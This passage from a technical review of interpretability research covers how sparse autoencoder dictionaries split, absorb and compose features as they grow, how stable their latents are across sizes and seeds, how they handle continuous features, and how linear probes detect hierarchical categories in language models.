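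Some of these latents may count as new only because novelty is measured by cosine similarity. A latent that combines four perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had a latent for all four. Error falls when such a latent is added, which shows that the smaller dictionary reconstructed those inputs badly, but that dictionary may have had the right latents and failed to activate them.

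A new latent also need not represent a new type. The latent for "make sure", which the smaller GPT-2 dictionary lacked, represents a phrase. The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary were one for words like "suggest" and "note" (similarity 0.35) and one for words like "surely" and "probably" (0.30).

Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to remove near-duplicates. They started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the larger ones in order of size, adding a latent only if its similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. The seven dictionaries they used, the largest of which has 49,152 latents, contain about 97,500 latents in total, and the combined dictionary had 40,214. After the researchers retrained its directions, it reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304 latents.

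The combined dictionary also used far more latents at once. At an earlier stage, when it had 10,485 latents, an average of 110 were active, compared with 44 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Removing near-duplicates shortened the list by more than half, but tens of thousands of latents remained.

### A dictionary of the dictionary

If large dictionaries contain many composites, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this by training a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. This *meta-dictionary* has 2,304 units and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction.

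Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into units for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital "E". The latent for rugby includes units for sports, Ireland, and words that start with "R". The latent for the Android operating system includes units for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

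To test whether the units describe the latents, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of one latent's units and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. "Scientist" and "famous person" are enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from latents for brackets or the weather, but not from latents for other physicists. GPT-4o-mini had also written each unit's description from examples of all the latents that use that unit, including the latent it later had to identify.

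The meta-dictionary looks like a compact ontology because it is about 21 times smaller than the dictionary it describes. It explains 55.47% of the variance of the latents' directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% in a 768-dimensional space. The latents clearly have a lot in common, but the meta-dictionary leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, which is too much to ignore.

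Part of the missing 45% may be what distinguishes individuals. The units for Einstein would also fit several other German physicists, and a model needs to tell them apart to continue a sentence about relativity. If that were all that was missing, the meta-dictionary would be doing what an ontology should, giving the types and leaving out the individuals. But it may also include types too rare to get a unit, or errors in the original dictionary's directions. The variance score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

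It also doesn't measure how much of the model's predictions the units cover, since it counts every latent equally, however often each one fires. The best clue to that coverage is that the units resemble latents in an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the units' directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-dictionary did only slightly worse. As the previous section showed, an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents recovers only about two percentage points less of the loss than one of 49,152.

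A list of about 2,300 units is therefore a plausible basic vocabulary for GPT-2, though using it makes prediction moderately worse. Some of the units, such as "starts with E" and "German", are properties rather than entity types. The list has three times as many units as the layer has dimensions, and fully describing a token still takes dozens of them.

### Why broad latents disappear, and how to keep them

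Larger dictionaries can be worse at representing concepts even when they preserve predictions better. *SAEBench* compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for several SAE designs. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with size. Absorption got worse, and so did most designs' scores on a test of how well an unwanted signal can be removed from a classifier. The classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and the researchers delete a few gender-related latents to see whether it gets better at recognising the profession itself. Deleting a few latents won't remove gender if it is spread over many narrow ones.

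The decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of deleted latents, so it wasn't only due to deleting a smaller share of a larger dictionary. But they trained all the dictionaries on the same amount of text, so the largest may have been less fully trained.

One SAE design largely avoided the problem. A *Matryoshka* SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their main version for Gemma-2-2B 65,536 latents, and required the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 to reconstruct the activation on their own as well. Apart from a term that revives unused latents, training minimises

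$$\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

where *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the sum runs over the five sizes.

This removes much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose one of the first 2,048 latents represents punctuation and a much later one represents commas. If the punctuation latent stopped firing on commas, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct commas badly, because it doesn't include the comma latent. The punctuation latent therefore has to keep firing on all punctuation, and the comma latent can add whatever is specific to commas.

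With 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed about one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. With more active latents, the two designs preserved the model's predictions about equally well.

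Bussmann and colleagues found similar effects with entity types in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on words for girls and women, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired on the names.

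The Matryoshka design also reduced composition. Meta-dictionaries trained on the latents' directions, as in the GPT-2 experiment, explained 55% of the variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary but only 42% for the Matryoshka dictionary of the same size. So ordinary dictionaries were compressible partly because training had introduced overlap. A better dictionary may be harder to reduce to a smaller set of units because it contains fewer composites.

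These results suggest that broad latents often disappear because the training objective favours narrow ones, even when the activations support both. They are weaker evidence that the network itself is organised as a hierarchy, because the nested objective imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary and the researcher chooses its levels. The absorption score is based on first letters, which are convenient to test but are not entity types. The Matryoshka SAE was also among the designs that missed most of the true features in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

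### What stays the same across sizes, data and random seeds

If there is a definite set of features to find, a latent from a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this prediction of their recovery principle on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, which a search engine can use to find passages with similar meanings. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors for about 90 million texts.

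A latent counted as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a partner whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Within each comparison, no latent could have more than one partner. For the Google model, the researchers also trained three of the dictionaries a second time from a different random starting point, or *seed*.

| Latents | Persistent, Google model | Persistent, Nvidia model | Matched with a second seed, Google model |
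|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) | 54.5% |

The persistence percentages aren't fully comparable between rows, because latents in the smallest dictionary need matches in eight larger dictionaries, while those in the 32,768-latent dictionary need matches in only two. But about 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through a 32-fold increase in size. If larger dictionaries replaced every latent with narrower ones, that figure would be much lower.

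Retraining the dictionary of 32,768 latents at the same size with a different seed preserved only 54.5% of them. Chance variation in training may therefore cause much of the dictionary's disagreement with larger ones, which helps explain its low figure. The persistent share hardly changed when the researchers used the retrained copy.

Common latents were more likely to persist. The persistent latent was more common in 80–92% of random pairs of one persistent and one non-persistent latent, in dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more. This fits the prediction that dictionaries of different sizes share the most common features.

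Peng and colleagues also compared pairs of dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, trained on different texts. In one pair, for example, one dictionary was trained on datasets built from Wikipedia and the other on datasets built from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. As a baseline, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Usually only about 1% of these matched, and never more than 15%, so the agreement between dictionaries doesn't just reflect similar overall variation in the texts.

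Agreement is lower in some language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once by the directions the latents write to the reconstruction and once by the patterns that activate them. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents in dictionaries of 32,768 were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

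Training more copies slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. A curve that levelled off above zero fitted the trend significantly better than one that fell to zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many copies one trained.

Many unmatched latents were harder to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. A single dictionary can therefore miss categories that another run would find, which makes a complete list harder to get. The network may still have a definite set of features. If the dictionaries are too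 small to hold them all, each run may find a different selection of the rarer ones.

Agreement between dictionaries also depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs that penalise the total strength of the latents than between TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active latents. Leask and colleagues used this penalty for GPT-2 and found that 94% of latents had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size. In Pythia-160M, agreement fell as dictionaries got wider and as more latents were active, and rose with longer training.

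### Broad categories that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues predicted that some general categories would disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones, as "pet" does in their theory of hierarchies. They tested this with the first letters of words. For each dictionary, they chose the single latent that best detected words starting with "a". The table shows how often that latent fired on words with four different second letters.

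| Latents | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The 2,048-latent dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which covered most of those words in place of the general latent. The largest dictionary also had these specific latents, but its general latent again covered nearly all the words.

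The researchers ran similar tests with cities, grouped by country and continent, and with species, grouped at six levels from genus to kingdom. At every level, single latents detected the categories best, on average, in one of the two largest dictionaries. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Lima in". The result for cities therefore shows that the model can produce the category when asked, but it doesn't show that the model represents the continent whenever a text mentions Lima.

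The largest dictionaries also used 128 active latents per input instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip in the middle disappeared. This suggests that the general category vanished mainly because too few latents could be active at once. If so, letting each input use more latents might bring a type back even in a much smaller dictionary.

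Using a correlation test, the researchers found 114,762 pairs of latents in the largest dictionary for the Google model in which one latent's activity implied the other's. One chain leads from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. This looks like a very large ontology of types, subtypes and individuals. Its general headings are useful partly because so many narrower latents fall under them.

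### No canonical set, or a stable core

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, but Peng and colleagues see evidence for such features in the latents that persist in larger dictionaries. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because stitching measures how much of the larger dictionary the smaller one lacks, while the persistence test measures how much of the smaller dictionary survives in the larger one. Even if every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 survived in a dictionary of 131,072, about 97% of the larger dictionary would have no one-to-one match.

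Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues describe latents in large dictionaries, such as the one for Einstein, as combinations of latents in small ones. Peng and colleagues describe latents in small dictionaries as mixtures of latents in large ones. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers films, while their largest dictionary has a separate latent for each. Both groups partly assume their answer, since Leask and colleagues treat the small set of units in their meta-dictionary as basic, and Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as basic.

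If larger dictionaries separate basic features, related latents should overlap less in them. This happened in the Google embedding model, where the median cosine similarity between latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Bussmann and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma-2-2B, where the latents in BatchTopK dictionaries shared more structure as the dictionaries grew to 36,864.

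Sparsity could explain this difference. The embedding dictionaries used 64 active latents at the smaller size and 128 at the larger, while the Gemma dictionaries in that comparison used between 22 and 32. A tight limit on the number of active latents encourages composites. The SAEs for GPT-2 used a penalty on total activation strength, which Dorrell showed favours narrow latents that include the general feature.

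But Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B over a wide range of active counts and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to remove it. In the embedding models, using 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lowered persistence from 72.6% to 58.7% for the Google model and from 69.4% to 63.6% for the Nvidia model. Peng and colleagues take this as support for raising the active count along with the dictionary size, but nobody knows the right number for a given model.

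The kind of model may matter as much. A vector that summarises a passage for search mostly has to represent its subject, and subjects fit naturally into categories such as music and jazz. A language model's activation at one token also has to help predict the next one, so it contains information about grammar, spelling and stock phrases like "make sure". A stable core might therefore be easier to find in embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

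The threshold for a match also affects the result. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two matched latents can differ considerably. If "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, a latent that combines them equally has a similarity of 0.71 with "pet". A type could therefore count as persistent when the larger dictionary had only a composite that included it. Comparing when latents fire would usually reveal such false matches, because a latent for dogs does not fire on other pets. When a match required a firing correlation of at least 0.7, persistence in the 4,096-latent dictionaries was 59.7% for the Google model and 66.4% for the Nvidia model. The core is somewhat smaller on this test, but still substantial.

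A stable core can still be large. The number of persistent latents for the Google model rises from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 as the starting dictionary grows. The 303 could be a good starting point for a short list of types, but they could reappear in every dictionary and still leave much of each vector unexplained. Peng and colleagues also compared the largest dictionaries for the two models and found about 11,000 latents that fired on largely the same texts. These include latents for broad subjects such as trade tariffs, but also for trigonometric half-angle identities and species of milkvetch, a genus of flowering plants.

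## Continuous features and unexplained error

Some features vary continuously, and a dictionary can use many latents to represent one of them, so counting latents can overstate the number of types. The count can also be too low, because every dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained, and that part may contain features that have no latent.

### Dividing a circle

Suppose a network represents the time of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, with Sunday night next to Monday morning. A dictionary covers the circle with *n* evenly spaced latents and may use one at a time. If a point lies at an angle *θ* from the nearest latent's direction, the best strength for that latent is cos *θ*, which leaves a squared error of sin² *θ*. The average over the circle is

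$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)\approx\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

| Latents | Time covered by each | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 day | 6.5% |
| 70 | 2.4 hours | 0.067% |
| 700 | 14 minutes | 0.00067% |

Each tenfold increase in dictionary size cuts the error about a hundredfold. The larger dictionaries add no new entity type, because all the latents represent times of the week. The seven latents could be interpreted as days, and the 700 as something like quarter-hours.

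Two perpendicular directions are enough to describe the circle exactly. Since latents can't have negative strengths, an SAE would use four latents, one for each end of each axis, with up to two active at once. But the usual penalty on total strength favours a finer division, because the strengths of the four latents add up to 4/π (about 1.27) on average, while a fine division brings the total close to 1.

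### When latents pile up

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when this effect would leave rare features without latents. (A *manifold* here is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.) They assume that each feature occupies its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to those of every other feature, and that each latent serves only one feature. Training then amounts to dividing *N* latents among the features so as to minimise

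$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is how often feature *i* occurs and *L<sub>i</sub>(n<sub>i</sub>)* is the training loss on it when it has *n<sub>i</sub>* latents.

If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and the best dictionary covers the *N* most common features. For continuous features, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. They also assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>. An extra latent for feature *i* then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−(1+β)</sup>. In the best division this gain is the same for every feature, which gives

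$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If *β* is less than *α*, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary grows, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as *N*<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger has latents for about five times as many features. If *β* is greater than *α*, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

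A single continuous feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. With *β* far below *α*, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents represented the continuous one.

Whether real models meet the condition is unknown. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from spheres of six to eight dimensions and measured a *β* of about 0.05. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But these points were all the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the best argument that real SAEs avoid the problem, because earlier work found such variation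 in language models.

A likely reason for the difference is that these SAEs activate a latent only above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.97, a latent activates on points within 14° of its direction at distance 1 and within 61° at distance 2, but on no points at distance 0.5. TopK SAEs have no fixed threshold, and Michaud and colleagues didn't test them, so the result may not apply to them.

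The value of *α* is even less certain. In two of Google's SAEs for Gemma, the frequency of latents fell as a power of their rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an *α* of about 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is 1 + *α*, so the measurements would make *α* negative, which is on the harmless side of the condition. The measurements also may not reflect the features' frequencies, since absorption and the division of continuous features both change how often latents fire. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an *α* between 0.07 and 0.34.

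Latents that finely divide a circle point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, so the researchers also searched directly for latents that close together. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE the researchers examined further, those neighbours never fired. An SAE for InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, had many more close pairs, though some may have been duplicates.

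The Gemma result makes it unlikely that many latents divide up circles very finely, but it doesn't rule out coarser divisions. Neighboring latents have a similarity of 0.97 when about 26 are spaced evenly around a circle, so a dictionary could give each of many circles a dozen latents and still pass the test. With neighbors at 0.97 similarity, a sphere in eight dimensions has room for more than 100,000 latents.

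### Continuous features in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined features in Llama 3.1 8B, including days of the week, years, temperatures and colours. The activations for each formed a smooth shape in a few dimensions. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. The shapes therefore affect what the model predicts.

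They distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent such a shape. In *capture*, one small group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, reconstructs every point on it. In *shattering*, different latents cover different parts of the shape. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents fire together, and no small group reconstructs the whole shape.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. To reconstruct a given shape, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape spanned, which indicates dilution. In the shape for years, some latents fired on years with the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade. Ten latents for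 digits and ten for decades could describe all 100 years of a century, but "year" is a single type, so neither 20 nor 100 is the number of types involved.

The number of active latents also matters. In a synthetic test with 48 known shapes and a dictionary of 512 latents, the dictionary captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with more, redundant latents fired. Peng and colleagues recovered missing general categories by allowing more active latents, but doing so might also spread continuous features across more latents.

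One remedy is to sort the latents of a trained dictionary into groups. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But they compared grouping methods on only three known shapes, with three latents each. They call grouping after training unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing. They don't report how many groups a whole dictionary contains.

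Comparing the similarity of latents' directions did not recover the groups. Two latents for the same continuous feature can be perpendicular, as some on the circle are. Searching for crowded latents, as Michaud and colleagues did, would therefore miss many that belong together. Stitching also matches latents by direction, so it could count another part of an already known feature as new.

### Building groups into the dictionary

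In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries in which each entry, or *block*, contains several directions instead of one. The strengths of these directions can be positive or negative. For each input, two of the three designs keep a fixed number of blocks, those with the largest overall strength. A block's overall strength shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual strengths show where on the shape the input lies. The time of the week would need only one block of two directions.

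On synthetic data made by adding known shapes together, single blocks explained 93–97% of the variance of the shapes they matched, compared with about 53% for single latents of a TopK SAE. The data fit the assumptions behind blocks exactly, so the result mainly shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

In real networks, single blocks captured some continuous features. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE latents in InceptionV1 for curves at different angles, but a single block of 16 directions responded to curves at every angle. In DINOv3, a recent image model from Meta, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on an object as the researchers moved a simulated sun around 12 3D models. An ordinary dictionary could split either feature among many latents.

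To compare whole dictionaries, Fel and colleagues use description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs. Naming which *k* of *G* blocks are active takes

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k}$$

bits. With 16 active blocks out of 8,192, this is 164 bits. If each block has three directions and the dictionary lists all 24,576 directions separately, naming the same 48 active directions takes 497 bits. The full comparison also counts the bits for the strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary itself, whose cost is spread over all the inputs.

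When both methods explained 80% of the variance, describing the DINOv3 activations took fewer bits with blocks than with an ordinary SAE. When a block's directions had to be perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions did best. In a less constrained design, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did as well as larger blocks. The differences near the optimum were small, so Fel and colleagues trust the general tendency more than any particular size.

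This doesn't quite show that the list is shorter. Both dictionaries in the comparison have the same number of entries, so the one with blocks of three contains three times as many directions as the SAE. Blocks reconstruct activations better with the same number of entries and the same number active, which implies that fewer blocks could reach the same coverage. That advantage shrinks as the dictionaries grow, because a large SAE can cover each shape with several latents. There may be no saving if one counts directions instead of entries.

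A block can also combine things that an ontology should separate. One block in DINOv3 covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, with a gradual transition between them. Counting it as one entry shortens the list, but the two vegetables must then be distinguished by the strengths inside the block. Fel and colleagues report that the average feature is about three-dimensional, even when blocks have 16 directions, but their measure depends heavily on the strongest direction in each block. By another of their measures, based on the entropy of the variance across directions, 16-direction blocks in two of the three designs used about ten dimensions. Such blocks might each hold several features.

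There is less evidence for language models, and Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks would suit language without changes. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) applied a similar method to GPT-2 and Mistral-7B and found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs. They also show that, with a fixed limit on active latents, the number of latents needed to reconstruct a feature accurately can grow exponentially with the feature's dimension. Grouping could therefore shorten the list greatly if language models have many multidimensional features, but none of these studies reports how many groups would be needed to match an ordinary dictionary's coverage of a language model.

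### What the reconstruction leaves out

The GPT-4 scaling formula includes an error that remains at any dictionary size. This prompted Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) to study the error, the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used about 247,000 activations and Google's SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation, and tested it on held-out activations.

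The linear map predicted between 30% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. For an SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which about 60 were active at a time, the predictable and unpredictable parts were roughly equal. Adding more latents while keeping about 60 active shrank the predictable part but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Allowing more latents to be active reduced the unpredictable part.

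Engels and colleagues think the predictable part of the error is mostly features that have no latent yet. If a missing feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to those the SAE has learned, a linear map can extract it from the activation. Some of the predictable error could also come from reconstructions being too small, since Google's SAEs shrink activations by about 10%. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so most of it pointed in other directions.

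They attribute the unpredictable part mostly to mistakes the SAE itself introduces, such as giving a latent the wrong strength. To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and added one kind of noise to the activations and another to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the two kinds of error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added.

Tests on the real error were less decisive. A new SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the unpredictable part. The first SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for parts that supposedly have different origins. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the active latents left the unpredictable part almost unchanged,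 so inaccurate selection by the encoder explains little of it.

Continuous features could contribute to the unpredictable part of the error. When seven latents divide the circle and only one is active at a time, a linear map can predict about 6% of the error. This is because the error grows towards the edge of each latent's range and then changes direction at the boundary. But the error falls quickly as latents are added. If such coarse divisions caused most of the unpredictable error, that error should have shrunk in larger dictionaries, unless the extra latents went to other features.

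Both parts of the error raise the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise. The predictable part is the better evidence that dictionaries miss features, but we can't tell from its size how many they miss, because rare features hardly affect an average. The predictable part may also include dense activity that doesn't divide into separate features.

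## Probing for named categories and their hierarchy

A dictionary produces latents, and the researcher then works out what they stand for. In probing, the researcher names the category first, and so can test directly for a type such as animal, city or profession, even if a dictionary has only narrower latents for it.

### Labels, held-out names and controls

To probe for "city", a researcher might collect 2,000 names, half of them cities, and run the model on a sentence containing each one. At a chosen layer, the researcher records the activation *x* at the last token of the name, because by then the model has read all of it. A linear probe then estimates

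$$P(\text{city}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the bias *b* using, say, 1,500 of the names, leaving the other 500 for testing. The test names have to be new because a probe on a layer of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, enough to fit practically any labelling of 1,500 names, including a random one.

If "Paris" appears in both the training and test sets, even in different sentences, the probe can memorize its label. One check is to give each name a random label and retrain the probe. If it still does well on the test sentences, it has memorized names rather than learned a category. Another check is to probe a copy of the network with random weights, since some categories can be read from the wording alone. A stricter split holds out whole branches of a hierarchy, for example by training on European and American places and testing on African and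 Asian ones.

The negative examples also determine what the probe detects. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect political content in general if the data contain only people's names, or people in general if the negatives are random words. A good set of negatives for "city" would therefore include countries, rivers and companies, as well as geographical words that don't name a place.

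These controls concern what the probe has learned. To find out whether the model relies on the same information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### How parents and children are arranged

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry for types and subtypes. They studied the unembedding, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the model compares with its final activation to score possible next tokens. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model is likely to name, without changing the chance that it names an animal at all. This holds if whatever distinguishes a bird from other animals is perpendicular to the vector for "animal":

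$$(v_{\text{bird}}-v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}}=0$$

If the same is true of fish, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the step from bird to fish is also perpendicular to "animal". Sibling categories form the corners of a *simplex*, a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma with 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind.

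A strict version of this arrangement saves no dimensions. Splitting a category into *c* children takes *c* − 1 dimensions, and the total for a whole tree is one less than the number of entries at the bottom. A tree with 28,000 towns wouldn't fit into a layer of 4,096 numbers, so the representations of at least the individual towns have to overlap.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular pattern turns up practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. It can arise, for example, from 100 unrelated vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, if any ten of them are labeled a subcategory. If the parent's vector is the average of all 100 and the child's is the average of the ten, the dot product of child and parent is 1/100, which is also the parent's squared length. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly perpendicular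 to the parent, even though the grouping is arbitrary. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors with a more elaborate method than averaging, but the example shows that perpendicularity alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy.

It also shows that shuffling the words among the categories, while keeping the shape of the tree, is a better control than pairing each child with a wrong parent. A wrong parent made from 100 other vectors gives a cosine of −0.30 instead of 0, so even these meaningless groups would seem to pass.

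Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used both controls. They derive a hierarchical arrangement from the fact that related words tend to occur near each other. If *P<sub>i</sub>* and *P<sub>j</sub>* are the frequencies of two words and *P<sub>ij</sub>* is how often they occur together, then

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

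is zero when the words meet as often as chance predicts and positive when they meet more often. On average it fell by about 71% with each extra step between two words in WordNet. Word2vec, an early method of learning word vectors, in effect builds them from the strongest patterns in this matrix. Nava and Wyart prove that in a symmetrical tree the strongest pattern reflects only the level of each word. The leading patterns that split the tree then run from broad to fine, with animals against plants first, and birds against fish and flowers against trees later.

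They sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 trees for each starting word, and compared the predicted patterns with word2vec and with the unembedding of Gemma 2B. Both matched the predictions substantially better than they did after the words were shuffled among the vectors. With the fitted rate of decay, a tree of seven words (organism, animal, plant, bird, fish, flower, tree) has seven patterns, but the two broadest, for level and for animal against plant, account for only about 45% of the vectors' total squared length.

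Vectors built from the fitted decay alone also came close to the perpendicular pattern that Park and colleagues described. Nava and Wyart conclude that a hierarchy in the geometry needn't come from a mechanism devoted to hierarchy. A model might arrange words by kind simply because of which other words appear near them, whether or not it later uses the kinds.

### Named entities in the middle layers

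The unembedding has vectors only for single tokens, so it has none for Babe Ruth. It also reveals little about the layers where the model determines what a name refers to. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the search to names of several tokens and to the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They also tested whether changing the supposed category changes the model's answer.

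Their method takes the activation *s* of a child, such as "Osaka", at one layer and the activation *o* of its parent, "Japan", at a later layer. It approximates the model's own computation between the two as a linear map,

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

where *W* is the average of the computation's derivatives over eight examples. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction for that parent's children:

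$$v_{\text{parent}}\propto W^{\dagger}(o-b)$$

Here *W*<sup>†</sup> is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions. The method assigns a new child to the parent whose vector has the largest product with the child's activation. Each level of each domain has its own map.

Sakata and colleagues held out whole branches, as in the example of African and Asian places, and kept only relations the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels. They are compared with those of a support vector machine (SVM), another linear classifier, which had the advantage of seeing some of the test data.

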